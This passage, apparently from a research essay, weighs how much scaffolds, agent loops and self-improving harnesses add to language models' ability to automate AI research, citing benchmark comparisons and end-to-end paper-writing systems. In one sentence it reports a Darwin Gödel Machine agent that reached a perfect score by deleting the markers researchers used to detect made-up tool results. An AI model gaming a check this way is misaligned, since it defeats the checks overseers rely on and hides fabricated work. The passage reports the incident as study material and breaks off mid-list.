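The parameter λ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. The estimates of *k* were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. At 0.6, the agent with the ten-hour horizon would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about half a minute. METR's own curve fits the data about equally well but gives a 99% horizon twenty times longer. Ord concluded that nobody really knows the horizons at high reliability.

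The falling failure rate may come from differences between tasks rather than from how agents behave. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time in every hour of an easy task and 50% of the time in every hour of a hard one, and half the tasks of each length are hard. It completes 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to fall from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second and 19% in the third, although it never changes within any task. This happens because hard tasks are more likely to fail in the early hours, so most of the three-hour tasks that the agent completes are easy.

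Zhao then tested the more basic assumption that the first half of a long task is as hard as the same steps on their own. The task was a chain of small sums, each starting from the previous answer. Qwen3-8B, a small open model that reasons before it answers, did 100 such chains eight times each. It got the first 24 steps all right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 when the chain continued to 48 steps. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, extending the chain from 48 steps to 96 lowered accuracy on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points.

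The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens for Qwen. Giving Qwen the correct answer at step 24 and asking for the rest as a new task brought the error rate back to that of a short task. These were small models doing sums in a single reply, without tools, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for agents. The formula for independent errors is therefore best treated as a rough guide. It may overestimate an agent's chance of success on long tasks, because the same step can be harder in a long task than in a short one.

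### Checks, notes and subagents

Some checks need no judgement. A syntax checker catches a broken edit immediately, and tests or a training run catch many of the remaining errors. Some scaffolds also run a check when the model signals that it has finished. A second model, or the same one with a fresh prompt, can also review the work. For the training script, a reviewer might notice an edit that lowers the loss by leaking test text into the training data, which would look like an improvement if the loss were the only check.

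Scaffolds use notes and summaries to manage the growing history. After 100 experiments, the record may no longer fit in the context window, and Zhao's results suggest that extra text can do harm well before then. SWE-agent reduces all but the last five results to a single line each. Other scaffolds have the model summarise older history or write notes to a file it can reread. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keeps notes from one session to the next. Any summary can leave out something important. If the record of the crash with 12 layers disappears, the agent may try 12 layers again. A file with one line per experiment, giving the change, the loss and whether the change was kept, prevents this and adds little text.

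A planner divides the goal into parts, and the scaffold can give each part to a subagent, which is another run of the loop that starts with a short history of its own. One subagent might search the literature for better optimisers while another finds out why the script runs out of memory. Each returns a short report, so the main agent doesn't have to read the full output behind it. Zhao's fresh start at step 24 worked in a similar way, but it relied on a correct intermediate answer. If a subagent's report is wrong, the main agent builds on the error and is less likely to notice it, because it hasn't seen the details.

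Opinions differ on how much of this structure is worthwhile. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Claude Code lets subagents start their own subagents, while the coding agent Aider deliberately has no subagents. MetaGPT assigns roles such as product manager, architect and engineer to different agents. The Agentless system replaced the agent loop with a fixed sequence of finding the bug, repairing it and testing the repair. It did about as well as agent loops on SWE-bench Lite. A fixed sequence can work for fixing bugs because the stages are known in advance, which is less often true of research.

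### Searching over whole programs

Karpathy's agent builds every change on the last one that worked, so it can get stuck if the next improvement needs two changes that each make the loss worse on their own. Other scaffolds keep many versions of the program and select which to develop.

AIDE, a scaffold that the company Weco AI described in 2025, arranges versions of a machine-learning script in a tree. The model first drafts several scripts, and the scaffold runs and scores each one. The scaffold then picks a script and prompts the model to fix it if it crashed, or to make one improvement if it ran. The result becomes a new branch. Since each score belongs to a particular script, the scaffold can return to an earlier version. Each prompt also needs to include only the chosen script and a summary of earlier attempts.

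AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from the same year, keeps a database of programs with their scores. It repeatedly shows a Gemini model some of the good ones, asks for a change, and scores the result. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, from 1969. It also sped up a calculation used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. This speedup was a real contribution to AI research by a scaffold around existing models, but people chose the calculation and wrote the program that scored each attempt. Systems that attempt whole papers, such as The AI Scientist, have to do more of the choosing and scoring themselves.

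### Scaffolds that AI improves

A scaffold is a program, so a model can rewrite it too. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS, 2024), Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune had a model write new agents as code. Their program tested each agent on a set of questions and added it to an archive, which the model read before writing the next. The best agents beat hand-designed ones by 13.6 points on a reading test and 14.4 points on a test of school mathematics in several languages. They still did better than the hand-designed ones when the researchers ran them with other models.

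The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Hu and colleagues, goes further by having a coding agent edit its own code. It starts with a simple agent and tests each new version on programming tasks. It keeps the working versions in an archive, including some weaker ones that might lead to better versions later. The agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on tasks from SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, while the model's weights stayed fixed. The changes included finer control over viewing and editing files, and making several attempts before choosing one. The improved agent also did better than the original with other models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

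These gains are large on the narrow reading, and their transfer to other models shows that the agent hadn't just adapted to one model's quirks. But the new tools resemble ones Yang and colleagues had designed by hand a year earlier, so the process mostly caught up with human engineering. The process also depended on a score that the agent couldn't easily cheat. In one experiment meant to stop the agent from making up tool results, a version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect made-up results.

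In 2026, researchers have turned to the harness as a whole. Guo and colleagues describe Meta-Harness, which searches over a harness's settings and code. Barbaste and colleagues summarise a system called Agentic Harness Engineering, which starts with only a command line and uses detailed records of its runs to change its tools, memory, subagents and the code connecting the model to its tools. The resulting harness also worked with models from other families. When the developers tested the parts separately, the tools, connecting code and long-term memory accounted for the improvement, while a better system prompt alone did not help.

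### Whether autoresearch is more than tuning

Karpathy's loop improves training, although only for a small model. Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Together, these changes cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%. This second test matters because some of the 20 changes could have helped only by luck. For example, one autoresearch run kept a new random seed (the number that sets the random choices in training), which is unlikely to help anywhere else.

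Critics replied that Karpathy had reinvented part of AutoML, a set of methods that companies have used for years to choose a model's design and settings automatically. Karpathy answered that older methods of searching for designs were useless by comparison, because his agent can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up on the internet.

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested this. They took 14 settings from Karpathy's script, such as the number of layers and the learning rates, and let standard tuning algorithms adjust them. Agents could either adjust the same settings or rewrite the code freely. Each method had 24 hours of training time and three runs, and started from a loss of about 0.991.

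| Method | Average best loss |
|---|---|
| Random settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent that rewrites code, with the open model Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 |
| Agent that rewrites code, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a tuning algorithm from 2011 | 0.9768 |
| Tuning algorithm combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

TPE and the Opus agent effectively tied, since their results differed by only 0.0002 and each varied by about ten times that much from run to run. An agent free to invent anything did no better than an algorithm that could only adjust 14 settings, although people had chosen sensible ranges for those settings. The best results came from the combined method, in which a tuning algorithm called CMA-ES suggested each experiment, and on 30% of them the model received the algorithm's internal estimates and could propose something else.

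In this study, two methods gave the Qwen model the full record of earlier experiments, yet ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of their trials, about as often as random search. TPE, a tuning algorithm, did so in 11%, because it keeps running estimates of which settings work, while the two methods left Qwen to work that out again from the record each time. Ferreira and colleagues had turned off Qwen's written reasoning, which probably made this harder. Opus, which rewrote code, ran out of memory in only 5% of trials.

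*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) defends the agents with data from 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam videos. The choice of architecture explained 94% of the differences in performance, and numerical settings only 6%. But this mainly shows that architecture mattered for this problem. Like AutoML, the agents chose from a fixed menu, which included six networks for processing images or video. The scores are also inconsistent, because the paper gives 0.9245 as the best result overall but 0.985 as the result after 50 experiments. Li attributes most of the improvement over the whole period to four bug fixes.

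On current evidence, the critics are mostly right about what the loop achieves on a small script, even if the agent works very differently from a tuning algorithm. Karpathy expects every leading laboratory to use such loops at a much larger scale, with many agents testing ideas on small models and moving the best ones up to larger models. He thinks the loops will work for any measure that takes reasonably little compute to evaluate, or that has a substitute that takes little compute. His script has only 630 lines and produces a result in five minutes. At a laboratory, someone must first find a small experiment whose result still holds for a large model, and the loop has no step for this.

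## Dividing the credit between scaffold and model

An AI agent's published score measures its model and scaffold together. When a company reports that its new agent fixes more bugs than the old one, it has usually changed both, and the score doesn't separate their effects. Only the scaffold's contribution is evidence for the narrow claim that prompting and scaffolding alone are enough to automate research.

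### Why the two contributions are hard to separate

In *Beyond the Model* (2026), Hu, Zhang and colleagues list public results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs. They include two Claude models, each in two scaffolds:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 62.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 69.0% |

Suppose a company first published the older model's score in mini-SWE-agent, and later the newer model's score in SWE-agent. The published score would rise by 16.2 points. If we change the model first, the model adds 12.1 points and the scaffold 4.1. If we change the scaffold first, the scaffold adds 9.6 points and the model 6.6. Both splits are valid, and they differ because SWE-agent helped the older model more than the newer one. We therefore can't subtract a fixed amount for SWE-agent from every score.

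To measure what a scaffold does for a particular model, researchers have to run that model in several scaffolds and keep everything else equal, including the model's version and reasoning settings, the tasks, internet access, and the limits on time and tokens. Oversights can easily outweigh the scaffold's effect. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, discarded their early runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models because the models had downloaded the real repair from GitHub in 71% of the attempts. They also cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

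Scores also vary by chance. Liu and Han report that ten runs of a single unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified can differ by up to 6 points. A researcher who runs each scaffold once and sees a 4-point gap therefore can't tell whether the scaffold caused it.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Five points may be easy to gain on one test and very hard on another. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a review from 2023, therefore converts improvements into training compute. The compute-equivalent gain of a method is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

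1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute *C*, without the method.
2. Measure the score with the method.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that would bring a model without the method up to the higher score.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

If the score rises by *b* points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and the method adds Δ points, then

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain}=\frac{C'}{C}=10^{\Delta/b}$$

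For example, if using ten times the training compute adds 5 points to a test score and a scaffold adds 4, the gain is 10^(4/5), or about 6.3. The scaffold raises that score as much as training with 6.3 times the compute would.

Small differences in either number change the gain a lot. If luck could move the measured improvement by two points either way, the gain could be anywhere from 2.5 to 16. On a test where tenfold training compute adds only 2 points, the same scaffold would have a gain of 100. The measure is not very informative near the top of a test, where more training barely raises the score.

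A scaffold with a gain of 6.3 may still take a lot of compute, because it uses more inference compute on every question. Suppose it uses 80 times as much as a single answer. A thousand-token answer from GPT-3 takes about a billionth of the model's training compute. The scaffold saves the compute of 5.3 additional training runs, and its extra inference would use that much after roughly 60 million questions. Someone with a few hard problems is better off with the scaffold, while a company with hundreds of millions of users might do better to train a larger model.

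The 2023 review covered five kinds of enhancement. Here is one example of each:

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Chain of thought | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Tools | Toolformer, trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
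| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing solutions | A trained verifier picks from 100 attempts | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | A small model learns from a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the methods in the review had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. The typical range given in its published summary is 5 to 30. Many of these figures are minimums. For instance, Toolformer beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so Toolformer's gain was more than 20. The researchers ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate.

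These figures describe models from before trained reasoning became common. The gains from Toolformer and the data methods support only the broad reading, because these methods change the model's weights, whereas chain-of-thought prompting and LATS do not.

The gains also depend heavily on the task. Training on human feedback improved InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, at following instructions as much as increasing its training compute more than 3,900 times would have, but it brought no gain on many other language tests. More training compute usually helps on most tasks, so a method that matches a tenfold increase in compute on one test helps less overall than the increase itself.

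We also can't simply multiply the gains of several methods. Two methods that each give a tenfold gain would give a hundredfold gain together only if they fixed different mistakes, and the review left open how much the methods add in combination. Hu and colleagues later tested this by adding parts to the scaffold mini-SWE-agent, running the model Qwen3.7-Max on a programming test. File tools alone added 4.6 points, and subagents designed for the task added 5.9. All the parts together added 7.4 points, well below the 10.5-point sum of those two gains, though the full set included some parts that lowered the score on their own.

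### Twenty-eight points or almost none

The comparisons that researchers published in 2026 seem to contradict each other. One of the largest effects in a controlled study comes from Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. GAIA's questions require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace gave 139 of them to five models, with three attempts at each question in each of three scaffolds. One scaffold was a ReAct loop. Another had the model act in turn as a planner, an actor and a rater of its own progress. A third had it write a complete plan, which a fresh run then carried out. The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points:

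| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Before the experiment, Starace registered a prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. Among the three Claude models, this held on the easier questions but failed on the harder ones, where Opus, the strongest, scored 56% in the ReAct loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

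The 28-point gap probably overstates the effect of the scaffold's structure. It excludes runs that crashed because of a software error involving Anthropic's service, and counting those runs as wrong answers halves the gap to 14 points. The ReAct loop also had a web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor. The other two scaffolds shared the same tools and raised Opus's odds of a right answer by similar factors, about 3.3 and 3.6, so the tools may explain much of the difference. Starace also ran every model without trained reasoning to limit costs, and a model that can't reason at length before it acts may have a greater need for a separate planning step.

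In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Dan, Da and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They ran three open models on 642 software tasks in mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a command line, and in Pi and OpenCode, which add tools for reading, searching and editing.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

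The choice of task explained 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. These percentages understate the scaffold's importance. Each attempt either passes or fails, so most of the variance comes from task difficulty and luck. Averaged over the three models, OpenCode solved 95.2% of the tasks and Pi 92.2%, a three-point range that corresponds to the scaffold's 0.3%. Averaged over the scaffolds, the models ranged over 8.5 points, from Inkling to Kimi K3, which corresponds to the model's 2.7%. Variance grows with the square of a difference, so the model's effect was about three times the scaffold's in points but nine times in variance.

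These models also had little room to improve. A model that already solves 96% of the tasks can gain at most four points from a better scaffold. Inkling had the most room, and its scores differed by 7.5 points.

The size of the effect also depends on the worst scaffold in the comparison. In results that Guo and colleagues gathered for their survey of agents, GPT-4o completed 13.1% of tasks on WebArena, a test of using websites, in a baseline without a full scaffold, 19.2% with the weakest scaffold, and 54.6% with the best. Comparing a scaffold with no scaffold tests whether a model needs one at all, and for most practical work it does. Dan and colleagues compared three competent scaffolds, which tests whether further engineering is worthwhile. The difference between good scaffolds can therefore be small even if the benefit of having one is very large.

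### Different scaffolds or different luck

Two scaffolds with the same score may solve different tasks. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five open-source scaffolds, all running GPT-4o, on the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite. The best scaffold fixed 147 bugs, but 184 were fixed by at least one of the five, and only 52 by all five. The paper concludes that the best scaffold missed 37 bugs that the same model could have fixed in another scaffold. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (Zarzycki, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a smaller Qwen model, which solved 100 of 411 issues in one scaffold and 101 in another, but only 63 in both.

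But running five scaffolds also means making five attempts, and coverage rises with repeated attempts even if nothing else changes. To separate the two effects, Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks they took from SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run typically changed 13% of the outcomes. Switching the scaffold also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%.

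They also checked whether one scaffold reliably solves particular tasks that another misses. For two Qwen models, they looked at the tasks that only one scaffold in a pair solved in each of the two rounds. It was the same scaffold both times in 5 cases and a different one in 7, which is about what chance would produce.

If GPT-4o's results vary as much as those of Liu and Han's models, repeating the best scaffold in Hao and colleagues' test would change about 39 of the 300 outcomes. Roughly half would be newly solved bugs, so luck could account for about 20 of the 37. Luck can't easily explain why the best scaffold solved 147 bugs and the other four solved only 102 to 119. The choice of scaffold clearly mattered for GPT-4o, but the benefit of combining several is probably much smaller than it looks. A user combining them would also need a reliable check for which scaffold's repair to keep.

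Liu and Han did find real effects in particular pairings of model and scaffold, some positive and some negative. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode did 8 to 9 points worse than the other two scaffolds on a larger set of tasks, probably because it did not prompt the model to continue when a reply reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode did 14 points better than mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 of the 45 tasks with each of the three scaffolds.

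The differences in token use and cost are often larger. Dan and colleagues report that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about the same amount in all three scaffolds. In Liu and Han's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode but did not solve detectably more tasks.

A simpler scaffold isn't always cheaper. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and each step resends the growing history, so the smaller scaffold used more tokens overall. A laboratory that halves its cost per task can run twice as many agents on the same budget, even if each agent succeeds no more often.

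### Do better models need scaffolds less?

On bug fixing, the advantage of elaborate scaffolds seems to shrink as models improve. In Guo and colleagues' survey, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on SWE-bench Verified, depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6% in open scaffolds. The comparison was not controlled, because the later range mixes two models and covers three scaffolds instead of six, and fewer scaffolds usually give a narrower range.

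Comparisons that use the same model with each scaffold are more convincing. In the results at the start of this section, SWE-agent's advantage over mini-SWE-agent fell from 9.6 points to 4.1 with the newer Claude model. This is partly because the newer model left fewer failures to fix, but SWE-agent also removed a smaller share of them, 12% compared with 20%. For another scaffold in the same data, the share hardly changed, from 22% to 21%, so having fewer failures to fix explains nearly all of the decline in its advantage.

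Hu and colleagues tested whether the trend holds for other kinds of work. They ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On 300 bug-fixing tasks, OpenCode's lead fell from 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. That drop is only about ten tasks, so luck could explain much of it. The trend for DeepSeek was less regular. The gains were larger for the middle models than for the weakest, but the two scaffolds almost tied on the strongest, at 34.3% and 33.7%.

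On ProgramBench, by contrast, where the agent must write a whole program that behaves like an existing one, only the latest models consistently did better in OpenCode. On the full test, OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max from 42.9% to 51.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 45.1% to 52.5%. Hu and colleagues saw a similar pattern on GitTaskBench, whose 54 tasks require the agent to work out its own way of using existing code. On these open-ended tasks, a model had to be capable enough before it could make use of the more complex scaffold.

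One reason is that fixing a bug usually involves a small change and a familiar sequence of steps, while building a program requires decisions about what to investigate. In one ProgramBench task, Qwen3.7-Max in mini-SWE-agent ran the existing program 133 times, wasted much of its budget and passed 25% of the tests. With specialised tools and subagents, it ran the program 43 times and passed 68%. In another task, it began writing code after only 3 trials in mini-SWE-agent and passed 62% of the tests. With the fuller scaffold, it ran 45 trials and passed 75%.

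More structure did not always help. Subagents with general roles, such as analysing requirements or designing the architecture, lowered scores. Compressing the history also lowered scores, by 4.9 points for Qwen, although it cut the tokens the model read by more than half. Hu and colleagues suggest that compression removed requirements the agent still needed.

*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) explains why such trends are easy to misread. Wang and Huang tested five scaffolds with four small models, from 0.75 to 4.7 billion weights, on 18 tasks. If one scaffold fails with every model, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds grows as models improve, because only the best scaffold's score can rise. If two scaffolds both reach full marks with the strongest model, the gap between them disappears. Adding a model from another family can create a peak in the middle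 of the trend. Wang and Huang found all three patterns in their data and concluded that they could not determine the trend.

Their results do show how much a very small model can need its scaffold. One scaffold had a rule that stopped the model from repeating a failing action. Without the rule, the 0.75-billion-weight model's average score fell by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model produced no output file for 8 of the 18 tasks. Wang and Huang wrote both this scaffold and the tasks, so the scaffold's lead over the others is weaker evidence than the effect of removing the rule.

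The best-supported conclusion is that scaffolds help less on a given kind of task once models are good at it, which doesn't mean they will help less on everything. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a newer test of command-line work, Guo and colleagues found that a typical model's scores still varied by 13.6 points between scaffolds. The scores came from public submissions with different settings, so some of the variation has other causes.

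### Whether training absorbs the scaffold

In 2019 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that make better use of computing power are the most effective in the end. He called this the "bitter lesson" of AI research. A scaffold contains many human ideas about how to do a task, such as when to plan and what to check. If Sutton's lesson applies here, developers will gain more by training models to make these decisions themselves, and scaffolds will shrink to little more than a loop and a set of tools.

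Models are already trained to do the reasoning that chain-of-thought prompting used to elicit, and Guo and colleagues describe developers now training them to plan, check their work and recover from errors. In their survey, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent, a tiny scaffold, and 77.6% in OpenHands, a far larger one. In three separate tests, Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code without the file-editing tools, without the command line, and in a version of Claude Code from a year earlier. Each time, the number of tasks it solved out of 45 was within one of its usual total. They also cite a study that tested 35 successive releases of one scaffold with a fixed model and found no significant improvement, while token use nearly doubled.

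A counterargument is that each new generation of models makes new kinds of scaffold worthwhile. A team of subagents is of little use if each one soon loses track of its job, but it may help once models can handle longer pieces of work. The ProgramBench results fit this view, because only the latest models consistently benefited from OpenCode. By the time models have learned one set of scaffolding techniques in training, developers may be using those stronger models in a more ambitious scaffold.

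Both arguments can be right about different tasks. Developers have worked on bug fixing for years and have many problems with automatic tests, so they have trained models to do much of what scaffolds used to do. Open-ended research is more like ProgramBench than bug fixing, which suggests that scaffolds will keep helping there and that training will replace them more slowly, because research has fewer tasks that a computer can grade.

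A model trained with one scaffold may not learn a general skill. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on the records of one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when they were run in another. Without that training, the models' scores varied far less between scaffolds. A developer who trains a model inside its own product may therefore improve the model's performance there without improving it much elsewhere.

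Over several generations, new models have usually added more than new scaffolds. In Guo and colleagues' figures, one scaffold's score on Terminal-Bench rose from 35.2% with GPT-5 to 64.7% with GPT-5.3-Codex. Moving GPT-5.3-Codex to the best scaffold in the survey raised the score to 78.4%. That 13.7-point gain is substantial on the narrow reading, but it is less than half of the 29.5 points that the newer models added.

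Even when a scaffold improves a fixed model's results, the gain may depend on a better model that helped write the scaffold. Hao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 study the records of GPT-5-mini's attempts and rewrite its instructions, tools and notes. Across 13 sets of tasks, GPT-5-mini averaged 66.2% with the rewritten scaffold, compared with 59.3% with a simple chain-of-thought scaffold. When GPT-5-mini rewrote its own scaffold, it did not beat scaffolds designed by people in most of the areas tested.

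## Tests on whole research projects

In most comparisons so far, people chose the problem and built the test used to check the answer. Premise 3 requires more, because a researcher also has to find a question worth answering and judge when the evidence has answered it. Since 2024, several groups have tested whether agents can do this by having them carry whole projects from an idea to a written result.

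### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, developed by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with academic partners, is a scaffold that produces complete machine-learning papers. As Yamada, Lange and colleagues explain in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), it works in four phases:

1. A model proposes research ideas within a field that the user names, each with a title, a rationale and a plan for experiments. The scaffold searches a database of published papers and discards ideas that are too similar to existing work.
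2. The model writes code for the experiments, the scaffold runs it, and the model takes notes on the results.
3. The model fills in a blank conference template section by section, using its notes and plots, and searches for papers to cite.
4. A separate program, the Automated Reviewer, has a model write five reviews and combine them into a decision to accept or reject.

The 2024 version needed a code template in which a person had set up a simple training run on a standard dataset. The system planned up to five experiments and ran them in order. If one crashed, a coding assistant received the error message and could try up to four times to fix it. The person who wrote the template had therefore chosen the topic, the data and the method to improve on, and the system looked for variations.

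*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) replaced the template with a tree search like AIDE's, in which the system writes its own starting code and develops several scripts in parallel. The system first gets a basic version working, then tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and finally removes parts of the method one at a time to find out which matter. After each stage, a model chooses the best script, and the next stage starts from that script. Producing a complete paper takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

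This is close to a pure test of the narrow reading. The version that Yamada and colleagues describe uses existing models: OpenAI's o3 for ideas, Claude Sonnet 4 for code and GPT-4o for judging plots. o3 had already been trained to reason, but the system itself adds only prompts and scaffolding to these models.

With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three papers to a workshop on negative results at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The team withdrew it, as planned from the start, but the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it otherwise. The other two papers fell short.

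The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. People also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, so we can't infer from one success in three how often the system would write an acceptable paper unattended. The workshop asked for negative results, which suits a system whose ideas often fail. The team's own researchers judged one of the three papers good enough for the workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

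The common faults they list concern both novelty and quality: naive or underdeveloped ideas, code that did not implement the idea it was meant to test, duplicated figures, and inaccurate citations. The literature search can show that an idea has already been published, but not whether a new idea is worth testing.

Yamada and colleagues also report that the papers improved with newer models and with larger searches, which would support premise 2. The scores behind this finding came from the Automated Reviewer, so it matters how good a judge that program is. On conference papers from 2025, which its model could not have seen in training, it had a balanced accuracy of 66%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's success rates on accepted and on rejected papers.) Human committees also manage 66% when researchers compare one committee's decisions with another's, but they make the opposite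 kind of mistake:

| Judge | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Human committee | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer | 52% | 17% |

If 10 out of 100 generated papers were good enough, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 8 of them and about 47 of the other 90, so roughly 85% of the papers it accepted would be bad. As with any lenient checker, generating more papers would not change that share. The reviewer may still be able to distinguish which of two batches is better on average, but a scaffold can't rely on it to find the good papers. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) likewise concludes that another AI reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, cannot be trusted on its own.

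### Papers graded by people who know the question

Human peer review is not a very good test either. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which NeurIPS, another leading conference, sent the same papers to two committees. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had reviewed them again. A developer can also submit many generated papers and report only the accepted ones, although Yamada and colleagues reported all three of theirs.

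Kirgis and colleagues therefore tried what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central questions from two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data of an unfamiliar kind. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, and had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credits for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

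The graders gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. But the engineering had gone well. With very little human help, the agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and assembled complete papers. Nine of the eleven colleagues the team had polled beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

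The agents went wrong in what they did with their results. Their initial hypotheses resembled those of the original authors, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave up on the ambitious ones within ten hours and settled for weaker claims. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after five hours. The other agent tried six hand-designed signals from inside the tabular model, found that none of them helped, and concluded that no internal signal would help, which its grader called "a huge leap".

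Criticism didn't lead the agents to fix their projects. Each agent could send its paper to a subagent that saw only the finished document and a review form. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it made many of the objections that the human graders later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but kept the same basic design. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a shortage of inference compute can't explain the result.

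Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But they complained about basic problems, such as unjustified data and conclusions that didn't follow, and the AI reviewer had noticed many of the same ones. This is fairly strong evidence that premise 3 did not hold for these models on open-ended questions in mid-2026.

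### Ten problems with a score

Agents have done much better on research with a numerical target. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, covers ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request). For each kind, agents had to find a way to train a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion weights, to misbehave less.

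Three to five public benchmarks defined each goal. On benchmark *b*, the measure is the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score of 1 that the training closes:

$$c_b=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}$$

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. A method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero, so an agent can't score well by improving just one.

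The scaffold first has four "librarian" agents write a shared survey of published methods. Five research agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then work in parallel for up to 48 hours, each repeating the same cycle:

1. The agent reads the survey and the current leaderboard, and writes a short paper describing the method it wants to try, before it has any results.
2. A monitor, which is another model, reads the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data or that copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
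3. The method gets about 30 minutes of training on one chip.
4. A separate program scores the trained model, and the scaffold posts the result on a forum that all five agents can read.

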